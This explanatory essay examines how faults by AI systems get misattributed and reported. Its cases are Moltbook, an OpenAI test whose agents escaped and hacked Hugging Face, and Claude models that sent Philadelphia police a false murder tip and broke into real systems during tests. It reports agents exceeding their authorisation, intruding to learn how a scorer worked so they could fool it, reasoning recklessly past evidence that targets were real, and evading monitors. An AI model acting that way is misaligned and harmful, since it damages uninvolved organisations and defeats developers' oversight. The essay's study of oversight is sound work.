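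In both cases, software had composed false statements about Shambaugh. But only the Ars article had named journalists and a publisher behind it, so he knew whom to ask for a correction. Readers also knew whom to blame, and left more than 1,300 comments under Ars's statement. They didn't need to know whether a person or a program had invented the words, because a reporter is responsible for a false quotation either way.

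The AI Incident Database reproduces the start of the retraction notice, which says that the story "did not meet our standards". Shambaugh asked Ars to give the specific reason for the retraction, because readers might otherwise conclude that the agent's attack had never happened.

### People posing as agents on Moltbook

Moltbook, the network that the operator blamed for changing the agent's personality, had opened two weeks before the article. It resembles Reddit, but its posts are supposed to come from AI agents. Field (2026) points out in *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots* that ordinary social networks struggle with bots posing as people, while Moltbook may have the opposite problem of people posing as bots. Its readers were therefore at risk of mistaking humans for machines, which in Turing test terms is a false alarm.

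In the best-known example, Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, shared screenshots of a post calling for private spaces where agents could talk without humans watching. He called what was happening on the site "takeoff-adjacent". "Takeoff" means a rapid rise in AI's abilities to far beyond the human level. Business Today (2026) reports that MIT Technology Review later found that a person pretending to be a bot had written the post. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* says instead that the screenshots were fake. In either case, readers had attributed to machines a wish for secrecy that a person had made up.

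People could easily pose as agents on Moltbook. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) notes that the site does not verify whether an account is run by an autonomous agent, an agent directed by a person, or a person. A security lapse in the first week also let people post under any agent's name.

The posts that became famous were probably a poor sample of the rest. Suppose that people write only 5% of posts, but that their posts are 20 times as likely to spread, because they know what will startle other people. People would then have written just over half of the posts that spread:

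$$\frac{5 \times 20}{5 \times 20 + 95 \times 1} \approx 51\%$$

These figures are invented, but they show how someone could be right that machines wrote nearly everything on Moltbook and still be wrong about half the posts they saw elsewhere.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure human involvement from the timing of posts. An OpenClaw agent wakes up on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, and decides whether to post. A person who tells it to post straight away breaks the rhythm. Li therefore calculated how irregular the gaps between each account's posts were, using the *coefficient of variation*:

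$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the gaps}}{\text{mean gap}}$$

An account that posts exactly every four hours has a CoV of 0. One with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours also posts every four hours on average, but its standard deviation is 6 hours, so its CoV is 1.5. Li counted accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% counted as autonomous, 54.8% counted as human-influenced and the rest fell in between. Li also traced six themes that had attracted attention, such as claims of consciousness and a crab-themed religion, and found that none had started with a clearly autonomous account.

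Shambaugh cited this study as estimating that 54% of Moltbook's activity came from "humans masquerading as bots", though he added that this might only mean people prompting their agents. But the 54% is a share of accounts, not activity, and it excludes the 82% of accounts that posted fewer than five times. Irregular posting could also come from an unreliable computer, or from an agent that posts only when it finds something to answer. Li had no accounts known to be autonomous or human-run to test the method on.

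Li's main check was a shutdown, after which operators had to reconnect their agents. The study says in one place that human-influenced accounts came back first, and in another that autonomous ones did. It also says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, but the start and end times it reports are nearly 68 hours apart. Its timing figures are therefore a rough sign that many operators intervened, and weak evidence of how many people posed as machines.

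Most human involvement was probably less deceptive than posing as a bot. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that people write the files that shape an agent's beliefs and manner, and that some may control the agent closely while others give it a lot of freedom. For *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 people with agents on Moltbook. All had configured their agents themselves and given them guidance or material, and some wanted to see their agents develop in unplanned directions. MIT Technology Review, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *On Moltbook*, described even the bots' own posts as "more puppetry than autonomy". That phrase fits an operator who dictates posts better than one who writes a page of instructions and waits to see what happens.

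A false alarm can waste overseers' time too. Someone alarmed by the post about private spaces might have reported it to a model's developer, who would then have looked for a fault that didn't exist. The report would have seemed plausible. Platformer notes that Claude, the Anthropic model behind many of Moltbook's agents, has a documented tendency to drift into talk of consciousness when it converses with copies of itself. To learn that a person had written the post, Anthropic would have needed to know which account posted it and whether Claude had produced the text.

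## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: an AI test taken for an outside attack

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, the site that had once hosted GPT-4chan, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems and that the company had told law enforcement. Five days later OpenAI said its own models had done it. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, and they had escaped the test and broken into Hugging Face without OpenAI noticing.

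Hugging Face recognised early that software was carrying out the intrusion, but it didn't know whose software it was or what it was for. It wrote its announcement as though someone had sent the software. OpenAI seems to have read the announcement the same way, although it was the only company with records that could have corrected this reading.

### Who knew what, and when

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test so that the results would reflect what the models could do. The dates below come mainly from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

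| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents break into its systems | Doesn't notice |
| By 16 July | Detects the break-in, tells law enforcement and publishes a disclosure | Hasn't connected its test with Hugging Face |
| 17 July | Hears from OpenAI, one of its customers | Asks whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Still doesn't know whose agent it was | Gets an alert about its own systems, traces it to the test and starts shutting the test down |
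| 20 July | Tells OpenAI that it has already replaced two of the stolen credentials | Finds Hugging Face credentials in its agents' files and contacts Hugging Face |
| 21 July | Says it believes OpenAI meant no harm | Announces that its models were responsible |

According to OpenAI, nothing about the alert on 19 July pointed to Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials (passwords and similar keys) among files that the agents had stored with another company, and they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them after its own break-in. This didn't prove that the agents were behind the break-in, since two intruders can steal the same password. But while investigating, Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.

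Other accounts differ slightly. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, relies on a talk OpenAI gave in early August and dates the company's first contact to 16 July instead of 17 July. Paganini (2026), in *Reuters*, summarises a Reuters report that OpenAI's staff found evidence in their logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. OpenAI complained of "several inaccuracies" in that report but didn't specify them. The two versions are compatible if staff learned over the weekend that their agents were misbehaving but didn't learn whom the agents had harmed until Monday.

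Outsiders have checked only part of OpenAI's account. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks, examine the agents' records. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI asked them to cover only the days up to 13 July. We therefore rely largely on OpenAI for when its staff realised what had happened, though Hugging Face could contradict what it says about the two companies' conversations.

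### How Hugging Face described the attacker

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the break-in as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". That was correct, and Hugging Face said it didn't know which model the agent used. It said someone might have *jailbroken* a company's model (tricked it into ignoring its rules) or used a freely downloadable model that had no such rules. "Either way," Hugging Face wrote, "the attacker was bound by no usage policy."

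Both possibilities involve an outsider who has got hold of a model and found a way around the usual safeguards. A third possibility was that the model's developer was running it without them. Hugging Face was right that the safeguards weren't working, but this was because OpenAI had turned them off, not because anyone had evaded them.

Hugging Face wrote of "the attacker's agents", which makes the attacker someone other than the agents. The word "attacker" alone proves little, because security specialists use it for whatever is doing the attacking. OpenAI's technical report calls files that its own agents made "attacker-controlled", and OpenAI clearly didn't mean that it had acted maliciously.

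Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, was more explicit in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), published the day before OpenAI's announcement. He said his company probably caught the attack "before the initiating humans were put in the loop". He was right that humans had started it and weren't watching, but he seems to have expected them to take over the attack once they looked, whereas OpenAI's staff would presumably have called it off.

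Hugging Face never named a culprit or a motive, and Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reported that the company hadn't attributed the attack to anyone. But the article also discussed nation-state hackers and cybercriminals who were developing AI tools, so a reader could easily conclude that one of them was responsible.

### Why an attack was the better guess

Criminals and spies often break into companies, but no one had publicly reported a break-in on this scale caused by a developer's test. OpenAI's report calls it the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation. Earlier that month, the security company Sysdig had also described a criminal intrusion that it called the first ransomware attack carried out entirely by an AI agent.

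Hugging Face did notice one clue that pointed towards a test. It wrote that the agent seemed to run on a "security-research harness", meaning software that researchers use to let a model carry out hacking tasks. Criminals can use researchers' tools too, so the clue had to compete with the base rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that a deliberate attack was 1,000 times as likely as a runaway test to begin with, and that signs of a research tool were 20 times as likely in a runaway test. The odds of an attack against a test would then be:

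$$\frac{1000}{1} \times \frac{1}{20} = \frac{50}{1}$$

Hugging Face would still have been right to think of an attacker first, though not to rule out a test.

The agent's behaviour was not decisive either. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's later report, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes his observation that it had marked every destructive command to cloud services as a simulation. But a careful thief would also avoid damage, because damage attracts attention. The agents also took private data from a cybersecurity benchmark, which looks like a clue in hindsight, but they took credentials and source code too, which any thief might want.

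The name of the OpenAI server was Hugging Face's best lead. It isn't clear when Hugging Face found the name, or what the company thought it meant before OpenAI called. Intruders often work through computers they have taken over, so the name could have meant that OpenAI was another victim.

Only OpenAI knew that a test was running, which models were in it, what instructions they had and which safeguards were off. It also had the agents' written reasoning. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions and used an AI model to reconstruct the break-in from it within hours. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* notes that this analysis explained some of what had happened but didn't identify the culprit.

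A company that finds an unknown agent in its systems should now consider it more likely that the agent came from an AI developer's test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also hacked real systems during tests.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI corrected the idea that an adversary was involved, but its own account of the models' motive may also have been wrong. It said the models had wanted the answers to the test and had guessed that Hugging Face might store them (OpenAI, 2026).

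Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after working at OpenAI's offices for six days. According to Forlini's summary, about 700 agents took part. The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They had already found a way to produce answers without solving the problems as intended, but they expected the scorer to reject those answers as cheating.

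OpenAI's technical report came out on the same day and still describes the break-in as an attempt to steal solutions. The investigators' version is better supported, because they specifically examined why agents had joined in, using what the agents wrote as they worked. A model's written reasoning may not fully explain why it acts, but Hugging Face didn't have even that reasoning in July. On either account, the agents weren't trying to harm Hugging Face.

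The test prompted the models to pursue "advanced exploitation using complex attack paths", so OpenAI wanted them to hack, but not to hack a real company. A Bluesky user argued on these grounds that the only intent involved came from the prompt. Forlini notes that OpenAI hasn't published the exact prompt, which makes it hard to judge how much its wording contributed to the intrusion.

### "Marketing"

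Some people doubted OpenAI's admission. One told Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer, that the story was "basically a marketing pitch for their models". Newton replies in *A big week for AI denialism* that this is ridiculous, because OpenAI had lost control of its models, the models had hacked a partner, and law enforcement was involved.

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, expected people to call the incident a marketing trick, and found 81 instances of the word "marketing" in the Hacker News discussion of it. He told those who believed this to "pull your heads out of the sand", because Hugging Face would now have to be in on the trick too.

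Hugging Face announced the break-in and went to law enforcement five days before OpenAI said anything. This is good evidence that the two companies didn't make the story up, because Hugging Face would have had to lie to both its users and the authorities. It is weaker evidence against the theory that OpenAI attacked an unsuspecting Hugging Face on purpose. But OpenAI would then have committed a serious crime for publicity and suffered heavily for it, since it paused some model work and delayed a release. Astral Codex Ten argues that a company wouldn't invent an incident that made it stop training, but allows that the argument fails if OpenAI had other reasons to stop.

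The 81 instances don't show how many people believed in a stunt. One commenter can use the word several times, and people arguing against the theory will probably use it too, as Willison did. Others use it while accepting that the break-in happened. A writer at Kudelski Security complained that OpenAI's account "reads more like a marketing document" than an incident summary, then added, "I'm not claiming this was a stunt." Martin Alderson, whose commentary Willison (2026) recommended the next day, had asked in his headline whether this was a runaway agent or "a very bad marketing stunt". A word search would count both sentences along with those from people who were certain it was staged. To measure the belief, someone would have to read the comments, sort them by what they claimed and count the people who wrote them, and the result would still cover only people who commented on Hacker News.

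Several critics made a more modest accusation, that OpenAI had presented a real failure in a flattering way. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow, for its article *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that the announcement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, objected that talk of AI "going rogue" moved the blame from the company to the model. The announcement gives the accusation some support. Its headline was about the two companies working as partners, and it invited security teams to apply for access to OpenAI's models. Hugging Face also had something to promote, because its business benefits when freely downloadable models are popular. Its disclosure praised the Chinese model of this kind that had analysed the logs after commercial models refused.

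These two accusations should have opposite effects on oversight. People who think a company invented its failure have no reason to ask how it will prevent another. Hutchins thought the failure was real and the publicity distracted from it, so he wanted to know why OpenAI had run the test in a poorly secured environment without watching it closely enough. In 2023, Gary Marcus briefly mistook a genuine complaint about Bing's chatbot for a hoax. People can disbelieve a company's admission even more easily, because they know AI companies like to advertise how powerful their models are.

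### What treating it as an attack achieved

Hugging Face responded as a company should to a hostile intruder. It closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, advised users to replace theirs and brought in outside specialists. Most of this would have been necessary whoever was responsible, and a company that took the intruder for a harmless experiment might have acted more slowly. It is uncertain how much further damage the response prevented, because the last activity OpenAI lists in Hugging Face's systems was on 13 July. In Astral Codex Ten's view, the agents had already achieved their goal and left.

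The response also unintentionally helped identify OpenAI as the source of the break-in. Hugging Face had investigated the theft and kept a list of the stolen credentials, so on 20 July it could tell OpenAI that the credentials were already on that list. Without those records, OpenAI might have had the stolen credentials replaced without learning that it had caused the break-in reported in the news.

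The report to law enforcement described an unknown attacker, so investigators would have had to trace the agent to OpenAI or learn about the test from someone who worked there. Reuters reported that the FBI had been alerted before OpenAI noticed anything, although the FBI declined to comment to Forlini. Investigators might eventually have used the server name to identify the source, but OpenAI identified it first.

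Hugging Face's public disclosure had a better chance, since OpenAI did read it. But a customer that reads about an attacker asks whether its data is safe, as OpenAI did. In February, Shambaugh had asked people who ran OpenClaw agents to check whether the one that attacked him was theirs. Hugging Face could similarly have asked AI developers to check whether the attack came from one of their security tests. If OpenAI had recognized its own test on 17 July, it could have stopped it two days earlier. Agents in the test were still attacking OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

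It's doubtful that a correct guess would have achieved much, though, because OpenAI had already made one. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, its staff correctly traced a security alert to ExploitGym. The employees on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. After a system failed on 4 July, staff discovered that agents had taken it over. Staff took the system offline, made repairs and let the cybersecurity tests resume on 7 July. Nobody in these two cases mistook the agents for hackers. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for handling incidents hadn't understood the significance of what the agents were doing, and it concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

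OpenAI now monitors its models' written reasoning more widely. It says the present system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. Because OpenAI expanded this monitoring after it knew what had gone wrong, the claim is better evidence that the system would catch a repeat of this incident than that it would catch a new kind of failure.

Once outsiders knew that OpenAI was responsible, they could ask how it had supervised its test. Delangue said on 21 July that he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. A lack of malice might have ended a search for a criminal, but it didn't excuse OpenAI's failure to watch its test. On 24 August Alabama's attorney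 general announced an investigation of the company, according to Reuters' *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), which mentions concerns about how AI companies control their systems.

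## Claude's actions on real websites in 2026 that no one reported

Anthropic's Claude models also acted on real websites and company systems during tests in 2026. Hugging Face had noticed that something had broken into its systems, but in the cases below, no one outside Anthropic told the company what had happened. Anthropic found out by searching its own test records. In one case, Claude's message had been in a police spam folder for more than two months.

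### A false tip about a murder

On the night of 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and then performed them. One page, on the police site PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, described a real killing and had a form for witnesses.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the text of the tip. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" around the street named on the page, but the page didn't describe the killer. It asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields blank. Anthropic had forbidden it to log in anywhere, open accounts, buy things, give out personal data or "submit anything destructive", but hadn't told it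 not to submit forms.

Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Nobody at Anthropic or the police had known about it before then, and the police didn't learn of it until Anthropic told them nine days later, on 7 October. A police spokesman confirmed the 7 October date in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), but a note on Anthropic's report gives 8 October. The two sides met on 8 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), which probably explains the difference.

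The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic said it had told them as soon as it finished its technical review. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) objects that the company shut down the test the day it found the tip, so it already knew enough to warn somebody. The objection seems fair, since the tip was only three sentences long, although Anthropic was also preparing to disclose several other cases that week.

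### Whether anyone read it

The police said the tip "was flagged as spam", which leaves open who or what flagged it. An officer could have read it, decided somebody was playing a prank and moved it to the spam folder. That would be the kind of mistake people made about GPT-4chan and MGonz.

The police almost certainly did not read Claude's false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia homicide before Anthropic contacted them. Novaknown, citing Ars Technica, writes that according to the police no person reviewed the tip. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police were unaware of it until Anthropic contacted them. Officers then found it in the site's records, and the email that should have alerted them was still in spam. Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) also describes the tip as "filtered out".

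The Philadelphia case shows a sorting system discarding a machine's tip, not a person misreading it. The department credited its human-review safeguards with limiting the damage, which might suggest that a person stopped the tip. But a rule that someone must check tips before detectives act on them is a safeguard even when a tip never reaches that check.

A spam filter sorts messages by whether the recipient is likely to want them, and it can do so without establishing who or what wrote them or whether the writer meant harm. The police haven't explained what triggered the filter. The blank contact fields may have contributed, but people who know something about a murder have good reasons to stay anonymous, so a police filter that discarded every unsigned tip would do a lot of damage.

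An officer who had read the tip might well have misjudged it, because nothing in the wording suggested that it came from a program making up examples. The sender asked for a call but left no number, so the officer could have suspected a hoaxer or a nervous witness who had changed his mind.

### "Example content"

Anthropic published its explanation, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, on 9 October 2026. The report groups the findings into four kinds of behaviour, one of which is submitting a sensitive form on a real website. According to the report, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, Claude "appears to have only been producing example content for the task" and wasn't trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal.

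This is plausible, because the model's task in the test was to produce examples. It also doesn't conflict with the police's objection, which was that an AI system had presented invented information as though it came from a person who knew something about a homicide. Even if the model was producing an example, the message wasn't labeled as one.

Anthropic also attributed most of the behaviour in the report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. Novaknown applies this explanation to the tip, but it fits badly because no restriction blocked the model. The instructions allowed forms, and the model didn't treat a false witness statement as destructive. Anthropic was both the operator and the developer here, so it was responsible for correcting the instructions as well as the model.

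Other form submissions look more like ordinary slips. In a related test, Anthropic told Claude to fill in forms and stop before the last step. Several times Claude submitted the form by mistake because it expected a confirmation page to come next. Novaknown also relays press reports that Anthropic's agents sent 20 visa applications through a US State Department form, one in May and 19 in August. All were incomplete, and the department processed none.

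### Three break-ins found in July

The search that eventually found the tip began with cybersecurity tests. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face, Anthropic started looking for similar cases in its own tests, and within a day it had found three. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs the company reviewed.

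Claude's task in the tests was to break into a made-up target. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, left them online. In the most serious case, Claude got access to several hundred rows of a database at a real company with the same name as the made-up target.

Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by 30 July, and neither had noticed the activity. Later in its post, Anthropic writes without qualification that the affected organisations hadn't detected it, but the company was still trying to reach the third, so two is the safer figure.

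In another of the three cases, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful package to PyPI, the public site where programmers get most Python software. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package after about an hour. By then 15 systems had downloaded and run it, including one at a security company, whose systems Claude then entered. The removal probably prevented more installations, but anyone at PyPI who wondered where the package came from would reasonably have suspected a criminal. Claude had opened the account itself, so a message to the account's owner probably wouldn't have reached Anthropic's staff.

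When Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a UK AI Security Institute test, the institute was in a much better position because it knew which model it was testing and who had built it. It reported the incident on 4 August.

Anthropic might have caught the break-ins sooner if it had been watching more closely. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from 31 August, concedes that the company monitored some high-risk tests but generally ran automated checks on only a sample of test records, after the tests were over. Sampling is a poor way to find something that happens in six runs out of 141,006. If the company checks a random share $s$ of the records, the chance that at least one of the six is among them is:

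$$1 - (1 - s)^6$$

That is about 6% if one record in a hundred is sampled, and 47% if one in ten is. Anthropic hasn't said how large its samples were, and whoever or whatever reviewed them would still have to recognise what was in them.

### How Anthropic changed its mind about the cause

In July, Anthropic described the three break-ins as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It wrote that the models had been "arguably reasonably" convinced that the systems they encountered were simulated, because Anthropic had told them so.

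Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published six weeks later on 9 September, gave much more weight to the models' own faults. It identified biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it carry on, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm in order to finish a task.

Much of the evidence came from experiments. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from various points in its record and made it clearer each time that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed other copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions, one at a time and without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to conclude that they were looking at real systems.

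The July post had also praised an internal research model for stopping once it realised its target was real. When Anthropic reran that case, the model kept attacking most of the time, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked the company with the same name, had recognised the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model was much less likely to continue.

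Anthropic wrote that it had been too confident in July about Claude's beliefs, because it had relied only on the model's own statements. This was also a misattribution, but in the opposite direction from most of those in earlier sections. People on Weibo saw malice in what were probably ordinary errors, while Anthropic at first saw an honest mistake in behaviour it later called misaligned. It still found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks, so in the terms used for the pear-tree reply, its explanation had changed from a faulty set-up to a careless author, not a hostile one.

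Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the break-ins. Monitors that read the model's reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen did better. According to the August post, reviewers at Anthropic had also sometimes rejected correct flags on faulty training exercises as false alarms.

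The first search was also incomplete. In August Anthropic came across records it had missed, which showed a fourth break-in, from January 2026. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Those records covered many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, but Anthropic hasn't said whether the Philadelphia test was among them.

All this is a reason to treat the "example content" explanation as provisional, as Anthropic does. Anthropic says its view of the October cases may change with further analysis.

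### Defences that assume the sender knows

| What Claude did | What it met | Outcome | How Anthropic found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent a false murder tip | Almost certainly a spam filter | Detectives never saw it | Its own review, 72 days later |
| Uploaded a harmful package | PyPI's automatic security systems | Removal after about an hour | Its own review in July |
| Broke into three organisations | In at least two, nothing that raised an alarm | Access to real systems and data | Its own review in July |

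People who build spam filters and security systems reasonably assume that whoever sends spam or malicious software does so on purpose. These senders already know what they did, and notifying them would only help them avoid the filter next time. The systems therefore don't need to determine what produced a message or notify its source.

A developer may not know that its model is misbehaving. Anthropic would have learned something new from a complaint from Philadelphia in July, and would have had every reason to act on it. But the filter handled the faulty model's message like any other unwanted message, and no one in Philadelphia saw it. If someone had seen it and blamed a troll, somebody else might at least have corrected that belief.

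### What the filter saved and what it cost

Without the filter, detectives might have spent hours looking for a person who didn't exist, near a street where real people live, and might have raised the hopes of the victim's family. Anthropic's mistake would then have been easier to discover, but people who had nothing to do with the test would have been harmed.

Recovering the lost information by hand would take time that a homicide unit needs for other work. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in every 1,000 messages in a spam folder comes from a malfunctioning AI agent, and that a careful reader recognises one in ten of those. Somebody would have to read 10,000 messages to identify one fault, which takes about 83 hours at 30 seconds each. A reader who did recognise the tip as a machine's work still could not have told whose machine it was.

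The filter also kept the message, and the police found it quickly once Anthropic had told them what to look for. Anthropic did miss an early warning, though it is uncertain how much that warning would have achieved. If Anthropic had heard about the tip in July, it might have tightened its form-filling tests before its agents sent 19 visa applications in August. But it had learned by 24 July that Claude was acting on real systems, and it still didn't stop the web-page test until 28 September. Novaknown explains that the review had started with the riskier tests and reached this kind last.

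A less obvious problem is that the fault can look less serious than it is. Anthropic said that the October cases had "minimal real-world impact". Novaknown replies that in Philadelphia the police department's spam filter limited the impact, not anything Anthropic had built. The same model could have sent the same three sentences to a police force with a weaker filter, and a detective might have acted on them. A company that ranks faults by the harm they have done will tend to put those caught by other people's defences near the bottom.

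Anthropic took the cases seriously enough to switch off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It has also built tools that, in its own tests, blocked every case in the October report.

It is hard to say how often this happens elsewhere. Novaknown cites Al Jazeera, which described the tip as the first known case of an AI sending false information of this kind to the authorities. But the tip became known only because the developer kept records of the test and read them. If the agent had belonged to someone who kept no records, the tip would probably still be unnoticed in the spam folder.

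## Labels, reporting channels and laws

Nobody read the Philadelphia tip, so misunderstanding was not the problem. Before anyone can correct a fault, someone has to notice it, recognise that a machine produced it and report it, and the report has to reach a person able to act. Misattribution is a failure at the recognition step, so the damage it does depends partly on how many faults are lost at the other steps.

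Suppose that machines make 1,000 faults. People notice 60% of them, recognise a machine in 40% of those, report half of what they recognise, and get 30% of their reports to someone able to act. All these rates are invented. The number of faults that reach such a person is:

$$1000 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 36$$

If people recognised machines twice as often, the figure would double to 72. The table shows what would happen if one stage worked perfectly and the others stayed the same.

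| What improves | Faults that reach someone able to act |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 36 |
| People notice every fault | 60 |
| People report every fault they recognise | 72 |
| People recognise a machine in every fault they notice | 90 |
| Every report reaches the right person | 120 |

Better routing would help most here because only 30% of reports reach the right person, the lowest of the four rates. With different rates, the ranking of improvements would change.

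A reporting channel could also work without people having to recognise machines. If a forum had a button for reporting anything strange, and didn't ask whether a machine was involved, the 40% would drop out of the calculation and reports of 90 faults would get through. That is as many as if everyone could recognise every machine, and a button is much easier to provide than that ability.

The figure of 90 is probably too high, though, because it uses reporting and routing rates for people who knew they had met a machine. The new channel adds 360 faults that people noticed but took for human behaviour, so their complaints will describe a rude stranger. A moderator who reads one may well agree and ban the account. The channel would receive 300 reports of machine faults in all, and at least 12% of them would have to reach the right person to match the original 36.

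The channel would also fill with complaints about real people. If people behave badly nine times as often as machines do, and users notice and report both at the same rates, the 300 reports of machine faults will arrive with 2,700 about people. If the staff have time to read only a third of the 3,000 reports, and forward 30% of the machine faults they read, they will forward 30 machine faults, fewer than before.

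Users may also report less often once they see that others report. *Do You Care Who Flagged This Post?* describes an experiment on a simulated social network in which participants saw harassing comments that another user, an AI system or an unidentified source had apparently flagged. Participants who could see who or what had flagged one comment were less likely to flag the next, presumably because they thought their help wasn't needed.

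### What users find and whom they tell

Researchers have studied parts of this process, but they don't seem to have measured all four rates for any one system. In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022) asked 23 people to look for harmful behaviour by algorithms. Participants started with Google's image search, then spent two weeks looking wherever they went online. Over those two weeks they sent in 160 reports, 74 about problems they came across by chance and 86 about problems they found by looking for them.

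Participants knew that the study was about algorithms, yet only 84 of the reports contained any sign that an algorithm was involved. Some people may have thought the algorithm too obvious to mention, and some of the other reports were probably about something else. But a company that accepted only complaints about algorithms would have rejected nearly half of what these users sent.

They also disagreed about the cause. Four participants thought Google had intended the results, while six thought the algorithm was neutral and only reflected its data. One participant complained of "a pretty narrow definition being pushed here" but also said that Google was "not hand picking this stuff". If people can hold both views, a form that makes them choose one will produce some unreliable answers.

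DeVos and colleagues then had small groups discuss some of the reports and write up the most important ones. The groups often couldn't work out from a report what had caused the problem. In one case, they wanted to know the user's search history and whether personalised advertising was switched on. A company can look such things up in its records, which most people who witness a fault can't see.

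Users can investigate a fault better when they can reproduce it. DeVos and colleagues describe how Twitter users came to suspect that the site's software for cropping pictures favoured white faces over Black ones. The users tested it on many pictures, compared results and argued about them in public. Someone who sees one strange reply on a gardening forum has much less evidence.

Many participants wanted a better way to tell companies about problems. One asked, "Who do I write to, to make this complaint?" Another was "not going to go out of my way to look for people to tell", and a third said that reports to Facebook or Instagram didn't lead to anything. One group member would have gone to a news agency, because developers might ignore a problem that made them money. Going to a news agency might have helped Deepa Gupta, whose complaint about Bing's chatbot sat on Microsoft's own forum for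 months.

More companies now ask for feedback. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 popular products with AI features and found that only eight had no way to give feedback. Many of the others used a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down, sometimes followed by a list of possible problems. These lists always covered poor answers but only sometimes covered harm, bias or offensive content. Some products had a separate "Report" option for those problems, which users might not have known to look for.

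Frik and colleagues worked with the online marketplace eBay and tested their own feedback tool on 13 eBay users. Participants readily used the thumbs buttons to report an unhelpful answer. When asked to imagine a more serious problem, such as a harmful answer, some ignored the buttons and looked for customer support or a reporting menu. Some expected to be able to tell the chatbot itself. The sample was small and the problems were imaginary, but the result suggests that a channel that works well for minor complaints can still miss serious ones.

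These channels are also meant for people who use the product. Frik and colleagues included only products with a clear AI label, so anyone who found the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons already knew a machine was involved. A bot's post on someone else's forum normally has no such button, and neither did the article attacking Scott Shambaugh. So some of the people most affected by a fault are not customers of the company that could fix it.

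Even when users vote, their votes may go unread. Training on votes can also make a model worse. In 2025, OpenAI reported that an update had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and Frik and colleagues note that one cause OpenAI identified was a training signal based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes.

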